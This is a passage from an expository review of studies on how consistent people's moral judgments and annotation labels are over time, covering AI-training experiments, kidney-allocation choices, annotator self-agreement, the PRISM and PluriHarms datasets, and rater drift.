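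Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had 213 people respond to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. In every round, they reminded this group with a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". They told the other 103 nothing about training.

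Those training the AI rejected more of the offers of $3 or less (p = 0.01), a difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation. They were no more likely to reject offers of $4 or more. The bonus was 5 percent of the winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting an unfair offer cost them at most 15 cents. In a second experiment, people training an AI that only others would face behaved the same way.

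Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) extended this work to five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, with roughly 200 to 300 people in each, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Afterwards, the researchers invited participants to play again and told them that their responses would not train an AI this time. People who had trained one before still behaved differently. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behavior had become a habit.

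People kept playing differently after the reason for doing so had gone, which counts against the idea that a cue stops working as soon as it disappears. This fits the hypothesis that an effect lasts when people learn something through practice. Someone who has rejected every low offer for 24 rounds has a simple rule they can apply when the same offers appear again.

The change may have causes other than habit. People may have remembered their earlier choices and wanted to be consistent, or thinking about what an AI should learn may have changed their view of which offers were acceptable. Some may have doubted that the researchers would stop using their answers. Those who chose to return may also have cared more about the game. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) ran three more experiments, reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI*, on how much people deliberate when they train an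 AI. The results suggest that people rely more on intuition, which is compatible with habit but doesn't rule out the other explanations. The ultimatum game experiments don't show whether the change would extend to a different task, such as choosing between chatbot answers.

Paid raters usually know that their work trains or tests an AI, so that knowledge would influence them in every session, whether or not it formed a habit. Their labels could be quite repeatable and still differ from the choices they would make for themselves. For example, a rater might enjoy a flattering answer but reject it because they don't want an AI to learn flattery.

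### Biased advice that people kept following

Raters increasingly work alongside AI systems, and an AI's suggestions can influence them even after the suggestions stop appearing. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, studied this with a medical task. Participants looked at pictures of tissue samples made up of dark and light cells and decided whether each came from a patient with a fictitious disease. The correct answer depended on which color was more common.

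Some participants also saw a "positive" or "negative" label, supposedly from an AI. The label was right for most samples but always wrong for those with a 40 to 60 ratio of dark to light cells. (The meaning of the colors was reversed for half of the participants.) In the first experiment, 169 students classified 60 samples, including ten with this ratio. Students who saw the labels got an average of 2.21 of these ten wrong, compared with 0.69 for those who didn't.

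The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, added a phase without advice. During the first phase, the assisted group misclassified 35 percent of the 40/60 samples and the unassisted group 6 percent. Once the advice stopped, these rates fell to 18 and 5 percent. The gap shrank from 29 percentage points to 13, so a little under half of the effect remained.

The AI's error also influenced how people classified samples that the AI had never labeled. Vicente and Matute added five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. People who had received advice classified an average of 2.91 of the five in the direction of the AI's error, compared with 2.15 for the others (d = 0.37).

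In the third experiment, 197 people worked both with and without the biased AI's advice, in different orders. Those who started with the advice misclassified 37 percent of the 40/60 samples with it and then 33 percent without it, even though the screen told them that the AI was now off. Those who started without the advice misclassified 7 percent on their own and then 37 percent with it, so practicing alone first offered no clear protection. Noticing mistakes in the advice didn't reliably protect people either, since about 81 percent of participants said they had detected some.

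Vicente and Matute propose two explanations. People may have stopped examining the samples closely and needed time to start again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. The results for the ambiguous samples favor a learned rule, because inattention alone would not push answers in one direction. But their claim that biased advice can influence people "in the long term" goes beyond the evidence. The phase without advice was part of the same experiment, and nobody tested the participants again days later.

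The task was also much simpler than rating AI outputs, and the participants were not doctors. The result still suggests a precaution for developers who use human labels to check an AI judge. Raters who have spent the morning looking at the judge's verdicts may not give independent labels that afternoon, even if the verdicts are hidden, so using raters who have never seen them would be safer.

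## How often people repeat their moral judgments

A developer can't tell whether a warning changed raters' labels without knowing how many labels would have changed anyway. Some of the best evidence comes from studies in which psychologists asked the same people for moral judgments on several occasions. These judgments resemble raters' decisions about whether an answer is harmful or unfair, but none of the participants rated AI outputs. The closest are the participants in studies of kidney allocation, who repeatedly chose between two patients while researchers tested how well a model could learn from their choices.

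### The same dilemma a week later

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, most of them British, six stories in which someone can save several lives by causing one death. In one story, a visitor to a chemical plant can push a switch that diverts poisonous gas from a room with five workers into a room with one. In another, a surgeon can kill a patient during a routine operation and use the organs to save five others. Participants rated whether the character should act, from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with 4 meaning neither. They rated the same stories again 6 to 8 days later, and 241 of them rated the stories a third time 6 to 8 days after that. The researchers changed the characters' names to make the stories harder to recognize.

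Ratings from the first two sessions had an average correlation of 0.66. About half of the ratings changed, by nearly two points on average. Many of those changes would not affect a yes-or-no label, but an average of 14 percent of participants moved from one side of the midpoint to the other, ranging from 8 percent in the surgeon case to 20 percent in the gas case. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale. Between the second and third sessions, the correlation rose to 0.74 and 12 percent of participants reversed. Judgments may become slightly more consistent with repetition, although the people who returned for a third session may already have been more consistent than the rest.

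The reversals were spread across many participants rather than concentrated in a few. Forty-six percent never reversed, 33 percent reversed once and 21 percent reversed more than once. If everyone had the same 14 percent chance of reversing on each dilemma, those figures would be about 40, 40 and 20 percent. Screening out the people who reversed most often would therefore have left most of the reversals in place.

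Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested three explanations. One was that sacrificial dilemmas produce unusually unstable answers because they are designed to be hard. Published retest correlations for other moral measures ranged from 0.44 to 0.82, and the correlation for dilemmas fell in the middle, though those measures used different scales and delays. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found, within a single study, that judgments about dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two moral questionnaires.

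Reversals can't come from people growing more confident and giving more extreme ratings the second time. Even among the smaller changes that stayed on one side of the midpoint, only 45 percent went toward the nearer end of the scale, about as many as chance would produce.

The last explanation, that people had thought about the stories and changed their minds for a reason, seems less likely than that they were torn about a particular story and could answer either way on a given day. Someone persuaded by an argument should stay persuaded, but people who had reversed on a dilemma between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of reversing on it again. Participants who said that thinking or talking about the stories had changed their minds accounted for only 19 percent of the reversals. Reasoned changes would have been better news for anyone who wants to learn from people's judgments.

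Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did not test whether circumstances such as tiredness or a bad mood affected participants' judgments. Experiments on mood and disgust have found weak results, so any one circumstance is unlikely to have a large effect, though many small effects could add up. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also acknowledge that people may judge more consistently in real life than in an online survey they don't take very seriously. Rating hundreds of items for pay is probably more like taking the survey.

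In a study of an intervention, the total number of reversals matters less than whether more people switch one way than the other. Fourteen percent of 288 people is about 40. If they switched at random, around 20 would switch in each direction, and a split at least as uneven as 27 to 13 would occur in roughly one study in 25. If a warning changed five people's answers, all in the intended direction, the effect would be indistinguishable from this random variation.

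### Why total scores are steadier than single answers

Luke and Gawronski (2021) found much higher stability over a longer period. They tested American online workers twice, a month apart, with a set of dilemmas that yields three scores for each person. Gawronski and Ng (2024) explain this method, the CNI model, in *Beyond Trolleyology*.

Every dilemma comes in four versions. In one example, the reader runs a hospital where a student has caught a contagious virus. In two versions, the only medication that stops the virus from spreading would kill her. The virus is deadly to children and the elderly in one of these, and causes stomach cramps in the other. In the remaining two versions, acting would save the student but could spread the virus. She will die unless the reader lets her out of quarantine for treatment at home, and the virus is again either deadly or mild.

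People who care about consequences (C) answer according to how dangerous the virus is. People who follow norms (N) refuse to give the fatal medication and agree to send the student home, whatever the danger to others. People who generally prefer inaction (I) say no to every proposed action. The model estimates the three tendencies from a person's answers. For instance, if someone would give the medication in 60 percent of the stories where doing so prevents greater harm, and in 35 percent of those where it doesn't, their C score is the difference, 0.25.

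C scores taken a month apart correlated at 0.81, and N scores at 0.84. Inaction scores correlated at only 0.41, partly because people's answers measured that tendency less consistently even within one session.

The C and N scores are steadier than single answers largely because they combine many of them. Suppose someone judges the same 48 dilemmas twice, with a 70 percent chance of approving the action in each. Their two answers to any one dilemma will match 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so about 20 of the 48 answers will change. But most changes from yes to no will be offset by changes from no to yes. The person will approve about 34 actions each time, and the two totals will usually differ by fewer than five. The total reflects the person's overall tendency to approve, which can stay constant while individual answers change. The CNI battery began with 24 dilemmas, and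 *To kill or not to kill*, a review of such measures, notes that researchers later doubled it to make it better suited to comparing individuals.

The difference between totals and single answers also makes studies harder to compare. Helzer and colleagues reported a retest correlation of 0.66 in 2017, which Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong say they replicated. But Helzer's team correlated each person's average over five yes-or-no dilemmas, whereas Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong correlated ratings of one dilemma at a time and then averaged the correlations. A single rating on a seven-point scale was therefore about as stable as an average of five yes-or-no answers, perhaps because the scale records how strongly people favor an answer.

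Combining answers does not remove the effect of a mood that influences all of them, so Luke and Gawronski's results also limit how much such moods can matter. Because the correlations were above 0.8, states specific to a session (such as mood), real changes of mind and remaining noise together account for at most about a fifth of the variance in C and N scores.

An intervention can shift a score that has a high retest correlation, because a shift that everyone shares does not affect the correlation. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) reports three experiments in which some participants were told to think about reasons that would justify their answers and others to go with their gut reactions. Thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to norms. So a short instruction can shift the N score within a session,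 even though it is the most stable of the three scores when nobody intervenes.

### Opinions that people regard as moral

Some opinions are also steadier than others. In *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time*, Luttrell and Togans (2020) asked 1,395 people for their opinions on a total of 19 topics, from coffee to same-sex marriage, and later asked them again. They also asked how far each opinion rested on the person's moral beliefs. Two people may both dislike eating meat, for example, one because of how farms treat animals and the other because of the taste.

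People's opinions changed less when they saw a stronger moral basis for them. If two people's first answers were ten points apart, their second answers were on average 8.5 points apart when they saw a strong moral basis for their opinions (one standard deviation above the average), and 7.3 points apart when they saw a weak one (one standard deviation below). The same difference appeared in all five studies. The table shows how much of an initial gap between people remained at the second survey.

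| Average delay | Topics | More moral | Less moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | Gambling, organic food, immigration reform, gun control, police officers | 74% | 65% |
| 18 days | Genetically modified food, recycling, vegetarianism, Donald Trump, Walmart | 85% | 64% |
| 23 days | Barack Obama, football, fast food, coffee, Muslims | 80% | 72% |
| 30 days | Affirmative action, marijuana legalization, same-sex marriage | 88% | 79% |
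| 58 days | Alcohol | 83% | 67% |

Opinions were at least as stable after two months as after five days. The studies differed in topics and participants, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the change happens within days and does not keep accumulating. This pattern would result from random variation between occasions but not from gradual changes of mind.

Moral conviction still predicted more stable opinions after Luttrell and Togans accounted for how certain people were and how mixed their feelings were. This depended on whether the individual saw the issue as moral, and it made no clear difference whether most people did. However, the effect is small, and it reversed for a few topics, including coffee and recycling. The researchers also didn't make anyone see an opinion as moral, so something else about these opinions could explain their stability.

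Using moral language is also different from holding a moral conviction. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that people who used moral language in tweets about COVID-19 vaccines were more likely to change their position over time, except when they wrote about protecting others or standing by their group.

If the survey results carry over to AI rating, raters who see a question as moral will change fewer of their answers even without an intervention. That would make a warning's effect easier to detect, but the effect might also be smaller. Luttrell and Togans cite several studies in which people resisted persuasion more when they saw a moral basis for their opinion, and others that found no such resistance.

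### Choosing who gets a kidney

In the kidney studies, participants picked one of two options, as raters of chatbot answers do. Boerstler and colleagues asked people to choose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 pairs, and participants could complete up to ten sessions on weekdays over two weeks. Six of the pairs came up in every session. The researchers kept changing the order of the patients and of the facts about them to make the repetition harder to notice.

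Three of the repeated pairs were easy and three were meant to be controversial. In one of the controversial pairs, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited 5 years and had one elderly dependent. The second would gain 20 years of life, had waited 3 years and had no dependents. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work. Participants chose the first patient 53 percent of the time.

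Boerstler and colleagues measured response stability, the share of times a person gives their most frequent answer when shown the same pair repeatedly. Someone who chooses the same patient in eight of ten presentations has a stability of 80 percent. The minimum is 50 percent because there are only two options. In the second and larger of their two studies, which analyzed answers from 52 people, average stability was at least 99 percent for each easy pair and between 86 and 88 percent for the controversial ones. Individuals ranged from 50 to 100 percent on the controversial pairs, and only five people never changed their answer on any of the six.

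These percentages look higher than the agreement a developer would see on a retest. If someone chooses the first patient 80 percent of the time, two of their answers will match only 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). For the controversial pairs, the averages and the spread between people imply that two answers from the same person would match about 80 percent of the time. That is still higher than the 68 percent agreement in the much smaller study where people rejudged pairs of chatbot answers after three days.

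The unstable answers were not careless. Participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2 percent of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For the pair described above, they averaged 13.7 seconds on these answers, compared with 9.1 seconds on the others.

Close decisions explain the instability better. Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each fact about the patients, then added up the weights to score each patient. The closer the two patients' scores were, the less stable the participant's answers were (a correlation of 0.43 for the controversial pairs).

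A person's answers can therefore vary even if their values stay the same. In the Bradley-Terry model, the closer a person's scores for the two patients are, the more the choice resembles a coin toss. Boerstler and colleagues point out that answers are least repeatable in hard cases, which also reveal the most about where a person draws the line. Developers who asked only easy questions would lose much of that information.

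### Stable answers and stable rules

Response stability covers only the questions that researchers repeat. Boerstler and colleagues also tested whether people used the same rule from one session to the next. They fitted a separate model to each participant's 60 answers from each session, then measured model stability, which is how often the participant's models from different sessions predicted the same choice across every possible pair of patients.

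The stability of a person's responses can differ from the stability of the rule behind them. A participant might always choose the patient with more dependents on Monday and the patient who has waited longer on Thursday. If one patient in the repeated pair has more dependents and has also waited longer, the participant will choose that patient on both days. Response stability is then 100 percent, although the rule has changed completely. Another participant might weigh dependents and waiting time the same way every day but see a repeated pair that is almost a tie. This participant's answer may change between presentations even though the rule hasn't.

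In the second study, models of two sessions from the same person agreed on 80 percent of pairs on average, only slightly more than the 73 percent for models of different people. Even a perfectly consistent person would not reach 100 percent, because 60 answers aren't enough to recover a rule exactly. When the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule, the resulting models agreed on 89 percent of pairs. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 80 and 89 percent as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next.

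The comparison does not establish that participants' values changed between sessions, because the simulated answers contained no mistakes or wavering, whereas the real participants wavered on close calls. Someone with constant values whose answers varied somewhat at random would also give the models different data in each session, and the models would agree less. A fairer comparison would simulate people who follow a fixed rule but depart from it as often as the real participants did.

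Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with many more people, analyzing 404 participants who gave valid answers in three to five sessions about 45 hours apart. Patients now differed in up to eight ways, including their criminal record and their chance of rejecting the kidney. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair of patients, and did so more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

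These figures probably understate the instability somewhat. With few presentations, even random answers tend to favor one side. Someone who answered by tossing a coin at each of the six presentations in three sessions would have an average stability of about 66 percent. The 404 people were also only a third of those who passed the attention checks, and those who kept coming back may have been more conscientious.

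Keswani and colleagues corrected model stability for chance agreement the way Cohen's kappa does. If the models from two sessions agree on 85 percent of pairs and would agree on 50 percent by chance, model stability is 0.35/0.50, or 0.70. The researchers then split participants at the median of each kind of stability, which gave four groups.

| Repeated answers | Rule from session to session | Participants | What happened over the sessions |
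|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Began with fairly simple rules and relied more and more on the most important fact |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more complex rules and simplified them |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept weighing many facts, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept weighing many facts and changed how much each one counted |

The least stable group is the hardest to interpret. Keswani and colleagues report that its members changed their weights more and more over the sessions, but the paper's measure sums the changes between consecutive sessions, so it can only rise. Random answers would also make the estimated weights vary. People in this group answered faster than those with unstable answers but stable rules, so some of them may have been giving the choices less thought. Others may really have been changing what they valued. The people who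 simplified their rules are also hard to interpret. They may have been getting tired or working out what mattered to them, and a developer might want to learn from their later answers only in the second case.

### How well a model predicts unstable people

Keswani and colleagues trained a separate small neural network for each participant, using 80 percent of that person's choices, and tested it on the rest. The networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. They also retrained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on choices pooled from all participants. Its error rates for the two groups differed by only 5 points, but it made more errors than the individual networks in every group.

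The network could have learned the right preferences and still had higher error. If someone departs from their own rule at random on 20 percent of choices, a network that has learned the rule perfectly will still be wrong about 20 percent of the time. The researchers also used stability to form the groups, so they had in effect sorted people partly by predictability.

Stronger evidence of real change comes from how the results varied over time. The researchers trained networks on one session and used them to predict choices in later ones. For the least stable group, errors increased with the number of questions since training in three of the four cases, and the fourth narrowly missed significance. Model stability also fell as the time between sessions grew, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). A gradual shift in how people decide would produce both results, whereas random wavering,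 or moods unrelated from one session to the next, would make predictions equally poor at any distance. Participants were also answering hundreds of similar questions, so any such shift could be due to practice, the passage of time, or both.

### Momentary noise or a session state

A participant who changes an answer between Monday and Thursday may have been in a different frame of mind, or may have been unsure on both days. Repeating the question within a session can help distinguish these explanations. Boerstler and colleagues did this in their second study, as did Keswani and colleagues. Both teams showed each of the six pairs twice per session, but neither reports how often the two answers matched, and both combine all the presentations into a single stability figure.

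The estimate that answers to the controversial pairs match about 80 percent of the time comes mostly from comparing answers given in different sessions. Someone who completed ten sessions answered each repeated question 20 times, which gives 190 possible comparisons between two answers, and only ten of those are within the same session. The match rate within a session is missing. The further it is above 80 percent, the more of the instability comes from something that differs between sessions.

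The researchers could calculate this from the answers they already have, though memory might raise the rate within a session. Keswani and colleagues' sessions lasted about 22 minutes, and some participants may have recognized a pair they had just seen, even with the patients swapped. The result would help developers decide when to ask for a second label. If the noise is momentary, a rater can judge a difficult comparison again the same afternoon, and the average of the two answers will be more reliable. If the noise lasts throughout a session, the rater has to give the second label on another day.

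## How raters' labels change over hours, weeks and months

People who label text for AI systems also change their answers when they see an item again. Researchers in natural language processing seldom measure self-agreement, which is how often one annotator gives the same item the same label twice. For *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched the field's main archive of more than 80,000 papers and found 56 that reported it, over half of them about machine translation. Most of the 56 studies had annotators relabel items within one session, when they may remember their first answer, and 15 gave too little detail to work out the delay between labels.

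### Labeling the same text weeks later

The team then ran its own experiment, in which 16 crowdworkers labeled 50 items for each of four tasks and labeled them again two weeks later. They judged whether a message was offensive, whether a text was positive, negative or objective, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether an expression referred to anything (the "it" in "it is raining" doesn't). *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) describes a related experiment with 96 texts that might count as hate speech. It reports results for 22 German speakers fluent in English who labeled the texts twice, two to eight weeks apart.

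The table gives the percentage of labels that matched.

| Task | Two different annotators | Same annotator, later |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3 | 74.4 |
| Positive, negative or objective | 63.6 | 69.2 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.6 | 72.6 |
| Whether an expression refers to anything | 76.2 | 80.5 |
| All four tasks | 66.7 | 74.2 |
| Hate speech | 64.2 | 74.5 |

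Annotators matched their own earlier labels only somewhat more often than they matched each other's. For the four tasks, the researchers chose items that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary items. But they did not choose the hate-speech texts that way, and the result was almost the same.

These figures also suggest how much of the disagreement between people reflects lasting differences. If one annotator calls a text hateful with probability p, another does so with probability q, and each answer is independent, then

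disagreement between the two = their average disagreement with themselves + (p − q)².

Across the four tasks, different annotators disagreed on 33.3 percent of labels, and individual annotators contradicted their own earlier labels on 25.8 percent. Lasting differences between people therefore account for only about 7.5 points, less than a quarter of the disagreement between annotators. The samples are small, but a developer who wants to treat disagreement as a sign of different values should first check how much of it comes from annotators changing their own answers.

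In the hate-speech experiment, the most consistent annotator repeated 91.6 percent of their labels, while the least consistent, who had passed every attention check, repeated only 20 percent. Guessing on a yes-or-no question would repeat about 50 percent, so this annotator must have changed their labeling systematically, for example by calling few texts hateful in one round and most of them hateful in the other.

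Raters agree less with their own earlier labels as time passes, at least at first. *Consistency is Key* describes two earlier experiments that compared different delays. Li and colleagues (2010) had annotators match words between a sentence and its translation, and found that agreement declined steadily over gaps of one week, two weeks and a month. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) found more inconsistency after a few days than after a few minutes. In the hate-speech experiment, agreement showed no further decline after the first two weeks, though few annotators had long gaps. Opinions on moral topics were likewise about as stable after two months as after a few days. On this limited evidence, a developer who retested raters after two weeks would find most of the inconsistency that would appear after two months.

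The majority label changed less often than individual raters' labels. Abercrombie and colleagues found that it was the same in both rounds for 88.4 percent of the hate-speech texts. Changes in opposite directions mostly cancel out in a vote, as they do in an average.

Researchers can measure whether a label is unstable, but they can't yet tell from agreement rates why it is. *Consistency is Key* proposes comparing self-agreement with agreement between people. An item would be a matter of perspective if people keep their own labels but differ from one another, and ambiguous or difficult if both kinds of agreement are low. To test this, two researchers independently classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They hardly agreed on some tasks (kappas ranged from 0.02 to 0.47), and their final categories did not predict either kind of agreement.

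### What the PRISM and PluriHarms figures measure

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same instability in ratings of AI. They searched two datasets for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot replies, 136 of 683 pairs (20 percent) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people scored the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot, 240 of 673 pairs (36 percent) were. Both figures include other things besides contradictions, so they don't measure exactly how often raters contradict themselves.

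In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. In the other 71, the person had scored two different texts. The team kept only the 44 cases in which the same chatbot had written both replies, and sorted them into non-attitudes, constructed preferences and other types.

Participants probably gave the two scores a short time apart, because the whole task, including a survey and six conversations, took 70 minutes on average (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). At the start of a conversation, participants scored up to four replies from different chatbots. From the second turn on, they scored two replies, shown together, from the chatbot they had liked best. Several of the 44 cases come from the middle of a conversation, such as a reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice." Some participants may therefore have seen two identical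 replies together, although Ghafouri and colleagues describe the scores as given on separate occasions.

Some participants may also have scored inconsistently because they left the slider in the middle, without having changed their minds. Of the nine PRISM cases that Ghafouri and colleagues print as examples, four include a score of exactly 50, among them the greeting that one person scored at 10, 50 and 100. The slider showed no numbers, so participants would rarely land on 50 by chance.

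An appendix makes the PRISM figures harder to interpret. At the same similarity threshold, it lists 43,933 pairs, 55 percent of them inconsistent. Most of these pairs are probably different replies to the same message, which raters should score differently when one is better. Four replies make six pairs, so the opening turns of 8,011 conversations could supply about 48,000 pairs. The paper also states that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56 percent of similar pairs. That figure is much closer to the appendix's 55 percent than to the overall rate of 20 percent, so it probably has the same problem.

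*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate 150 requests, with no repeats, in a different random order for each person. The median participant took 65 minutes, including a long questionnaire. A language model wrote the requests by producing 11 versions of each of several thousand originals, ranging from harmless to clearly dangerous, so similar requests in the final set can differ in harmfulness by design.

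The 673 observations come from seven pairs of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three pairs asked for the same thing in different words and that four did not. In one of the four, the first request asks how a school records grades, and the second asks what personal details the school keeps, such as names and grades. Their average harm scores were 28 and 51, a difference that seems reasonable. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistent observations, the rater gave the request that Ghafouri and colleagues considered worse a score more than 15 points higher than the other, as they thought a rater should.

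The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test. On these, 29 percent of raters' scores differed by more than 15 points between the two wordings, and 17 percent by more than 30. The difference exceeded 15 points for 11 percent of raters on a pair about where Goldman Sachs executives studied, 37 percent on a pair about finding security flaws in software, and 42 percent on a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls. The average score for the reactor request fell from 80 to 65 between the first wording and the second. Since raters saw the requests in random order, many of them must have reacted to the wording. Some may have thought the first version, a request for a rapid increase in reactivity while ignoring alarms, was really more dangerous than the second, a request for maximum power output.

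Both datasets show that ratings can vary a good deal within an hour, especially when the wording changes, but they provide little evidence about how ratings change over weeks.

### Who counts as an inconsistent rater

The finding that removing inconsistent PluriHarms raters reverses 18.6 percent of majority verdicts depends on how Ghafouri and colleagues identified those raters. They did not use repeated or reworded requests. Instead, they sorted the 150 requests into themes, such as privacy, and calculated for each rater

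inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / average variance of random sets of that rater's scores.

A ratio near 1 means a person's scores for privacy requests vary about as much as their scores for requests picked at random. Scores with a lower ratio count as more consistent.

Requests within a theme are supposed to differ, so a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that a rater is inconsistent. Suppose five privacy requests range from harmless to dangerous. A rater who scores them 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95 may be distinguishing them correctly, while one who scores them 85, 88, 90, 92 and 95 may be reacting only to the topic. The first rater's scores vary far more within the theme, which raises the ratio. Researchers could check whether the supposedly inconsistent raters' scores follow the intended level of harm more or less closely than other raters' scores do.

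Dividing by the rater's own overall variance keeps people from counting as consistent merely because they score everything near the top, but the measure may still favor strict raters. When a strict rater considers nearly everything in a theme extremely harmful, their scores bunch near 100 because the scale ends there. Their lower scores in milder themes keep their overall variance up, so the ratio for the severe theme is low. This may partly explain why the more consistent half of raters gave scores 13 points higher on average.

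The 18.6 percent is also uncertain. The detailed results come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per request and took the majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11 percent, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure may be the sum of the two, which is 28 requests, or 18.7 percent. Removing half of the raters at random would also change some close verdicts, and PluriHarms has many of those because its makers deliberately included borderline requests. The simulation didn't test random removal, so we don't know how many of the changes come from removing inconsistent raters specifically.

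True repeats would avoid these problems cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in another session. At 50 cents per rating, repeating 5 percent of 10,000 ratings costs $250. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but that gives only a rough idea of one person's consistency and is more useful for judging a whole group. If someone matches their earlier label on 15 of 20 repeats, their true rate could plausibly be from about 55 to 95 percent.

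### One reader and three myths

Some parts of a judgment may be more stable over time than others. In Shvets's *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), one expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "contact", "disruption" or "return". The reader did this three times for each myth, with five weeks to ten months between readings.

The segment boundaries were much more repeatable than the labels. Depending on the myth, kappa was between 0.47 and 0.73 for boundaries and between 0.17 and 0.29 for labels. The reader had invented the labels, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the difference. The delay can't explain it either, because both figures come from the same readings.

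In two of the myths, the reader went through much the same sequence of labels each time but often started a label one step earlier or later. In one of these myths, the reader started the same label one step apart in two readings 30 times, compared with 12 expected by chance. The reader seems to have kept a general sense of the story but changed their mind about where one stage ended and the next began.

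Shvets presents this as a case study of a method, and it involved only one person, doing an unusual task with labels that had names but no definitions. It suggests that a person rating AI output may pick out the same troubling sentence every time but call it misleading one month and harmful the next. Developers could check whether this happens. If so, asking raters to mark the sentence as well as label it would preserve the more repeatable part of their judgment.

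### Causes of drift

Annotator drift is a systematic change over time in how an annotator labels comparable items. It can move the labels in one direction, whereas random inconsistency makes them noisier. The possible causes of drift produce different patterns in the labels.

Fatigue builds up during a session and should mostly disappear by the next day. Tired raters may take shortcuts, such as preferring the shorter answer or avoiding the ends of the scale. A plot of their ratings would show the same change in each session, with a partial or full recovery in between. A simple test would be to compare the scores for the first 50 and last 50 requests each person saw in PluriHarms. Each person saw the requests in a different random order, so the two sets were equally harmful on average across raters, and any overall difference in scores would have to come from the raters.

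Learning should last from one session to the next. New raters learn what a task requires as they work, which is one reason buyers expect to discard more of a vendor's early batches. Training and supervision may also make labels more repeatable. Abercrombie and colleagues mention a project in which closely supervised experts labeled abusive language with a self-agreement kappa of 0.89, compared with 0.49 for the crowdworkers in their own study. Since the two groups labeled different texts, the gap doesn't show how much supervision contributed.

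Order effects come from the items a rater has just seen. A mildly rude answer may look harmless after a violent threat and offensive after ten polite replies. Raters may also use an earlier score as a reference point, which is why Kirk and colleagues hid the numbers on their slider. If each rater sees the items in a different random order, these effects mostly cancel in an item's average score. If everyone sees the same order, they remain in the average no matter how many raters are added.

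Raters' standards can also change. Examination boards have studied this for years, because a student's grade should not depend on the day on which someone marks the essay. A common method, the many-facet Rasch model, has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model used for AI preferences:

log odds of giving a score of k instead of k − 1 = quality of the essay − severity of the marker − difficulty of step k.

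When the right-hand side is zero, the marker is equally likely to give either score. If the marker's severity then rises by 0.5, the chance of the higher score falls from 50 to 38 percent. Estimating severity separately for each day shows whether a marker is getting stricter.

*Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (Myford and Wolfe, 2009) studied the scoring of the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American high school students take for college credit. Some markers' accuracy changed as scoring went on, and others changed how they used the points on the scale. *Rater Effects on Essay Scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) studied a national writing test for 14-year-olds in England. It found no significant drift toward strictness or leniency overall, but individual markers' severity was unstable over time.

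People who grade AI outputs can also discover their standards while grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed nine practitioners as they graded a language model's outputs to build an automatic evaluator. Grading led the practitioners to add new criteria and reinterpret existing ones, which the researchers call criteria drift. For example, a person might not think to penalize needless apologies until the tenth answer that contains one. The first nine labels then reflect a different standard from the rest. A low self-agreement score for those items may therefore be a sign of improvement, and regrading them would fix the inconsistency.

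Standards can change across a whole society, too. *Consistency is Key* suggests that events such as the #MeToo movement could lead people to agree with one another at any given time but not with their own earlier labels.

Some changes in labels have little to do with the rater's standards. If a developer revises the guidelines, everyone's labels may change on the same day. If the developer starts collecting ratings for a newer model, scores may rise because the answers are better. A rater may also start using a chatbot to do the work. Shvets cites a 2023 estimate that 33 to 46 percent of crowdworkers on a writing task had used a language model. If a rater started doing this halfway through a contract, their labels could suddenly become more consistent but reflect less of their own judgment.

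### Separating the rater from the material

Anchor items are a fixed set of items that raters see again at intervals, mixed in with new ones. Because the anchors stay the same, a change in their scores must come from the raters or the rating conditions. The table shows average harm scores in the first and sixth weeks of an imaginary project.

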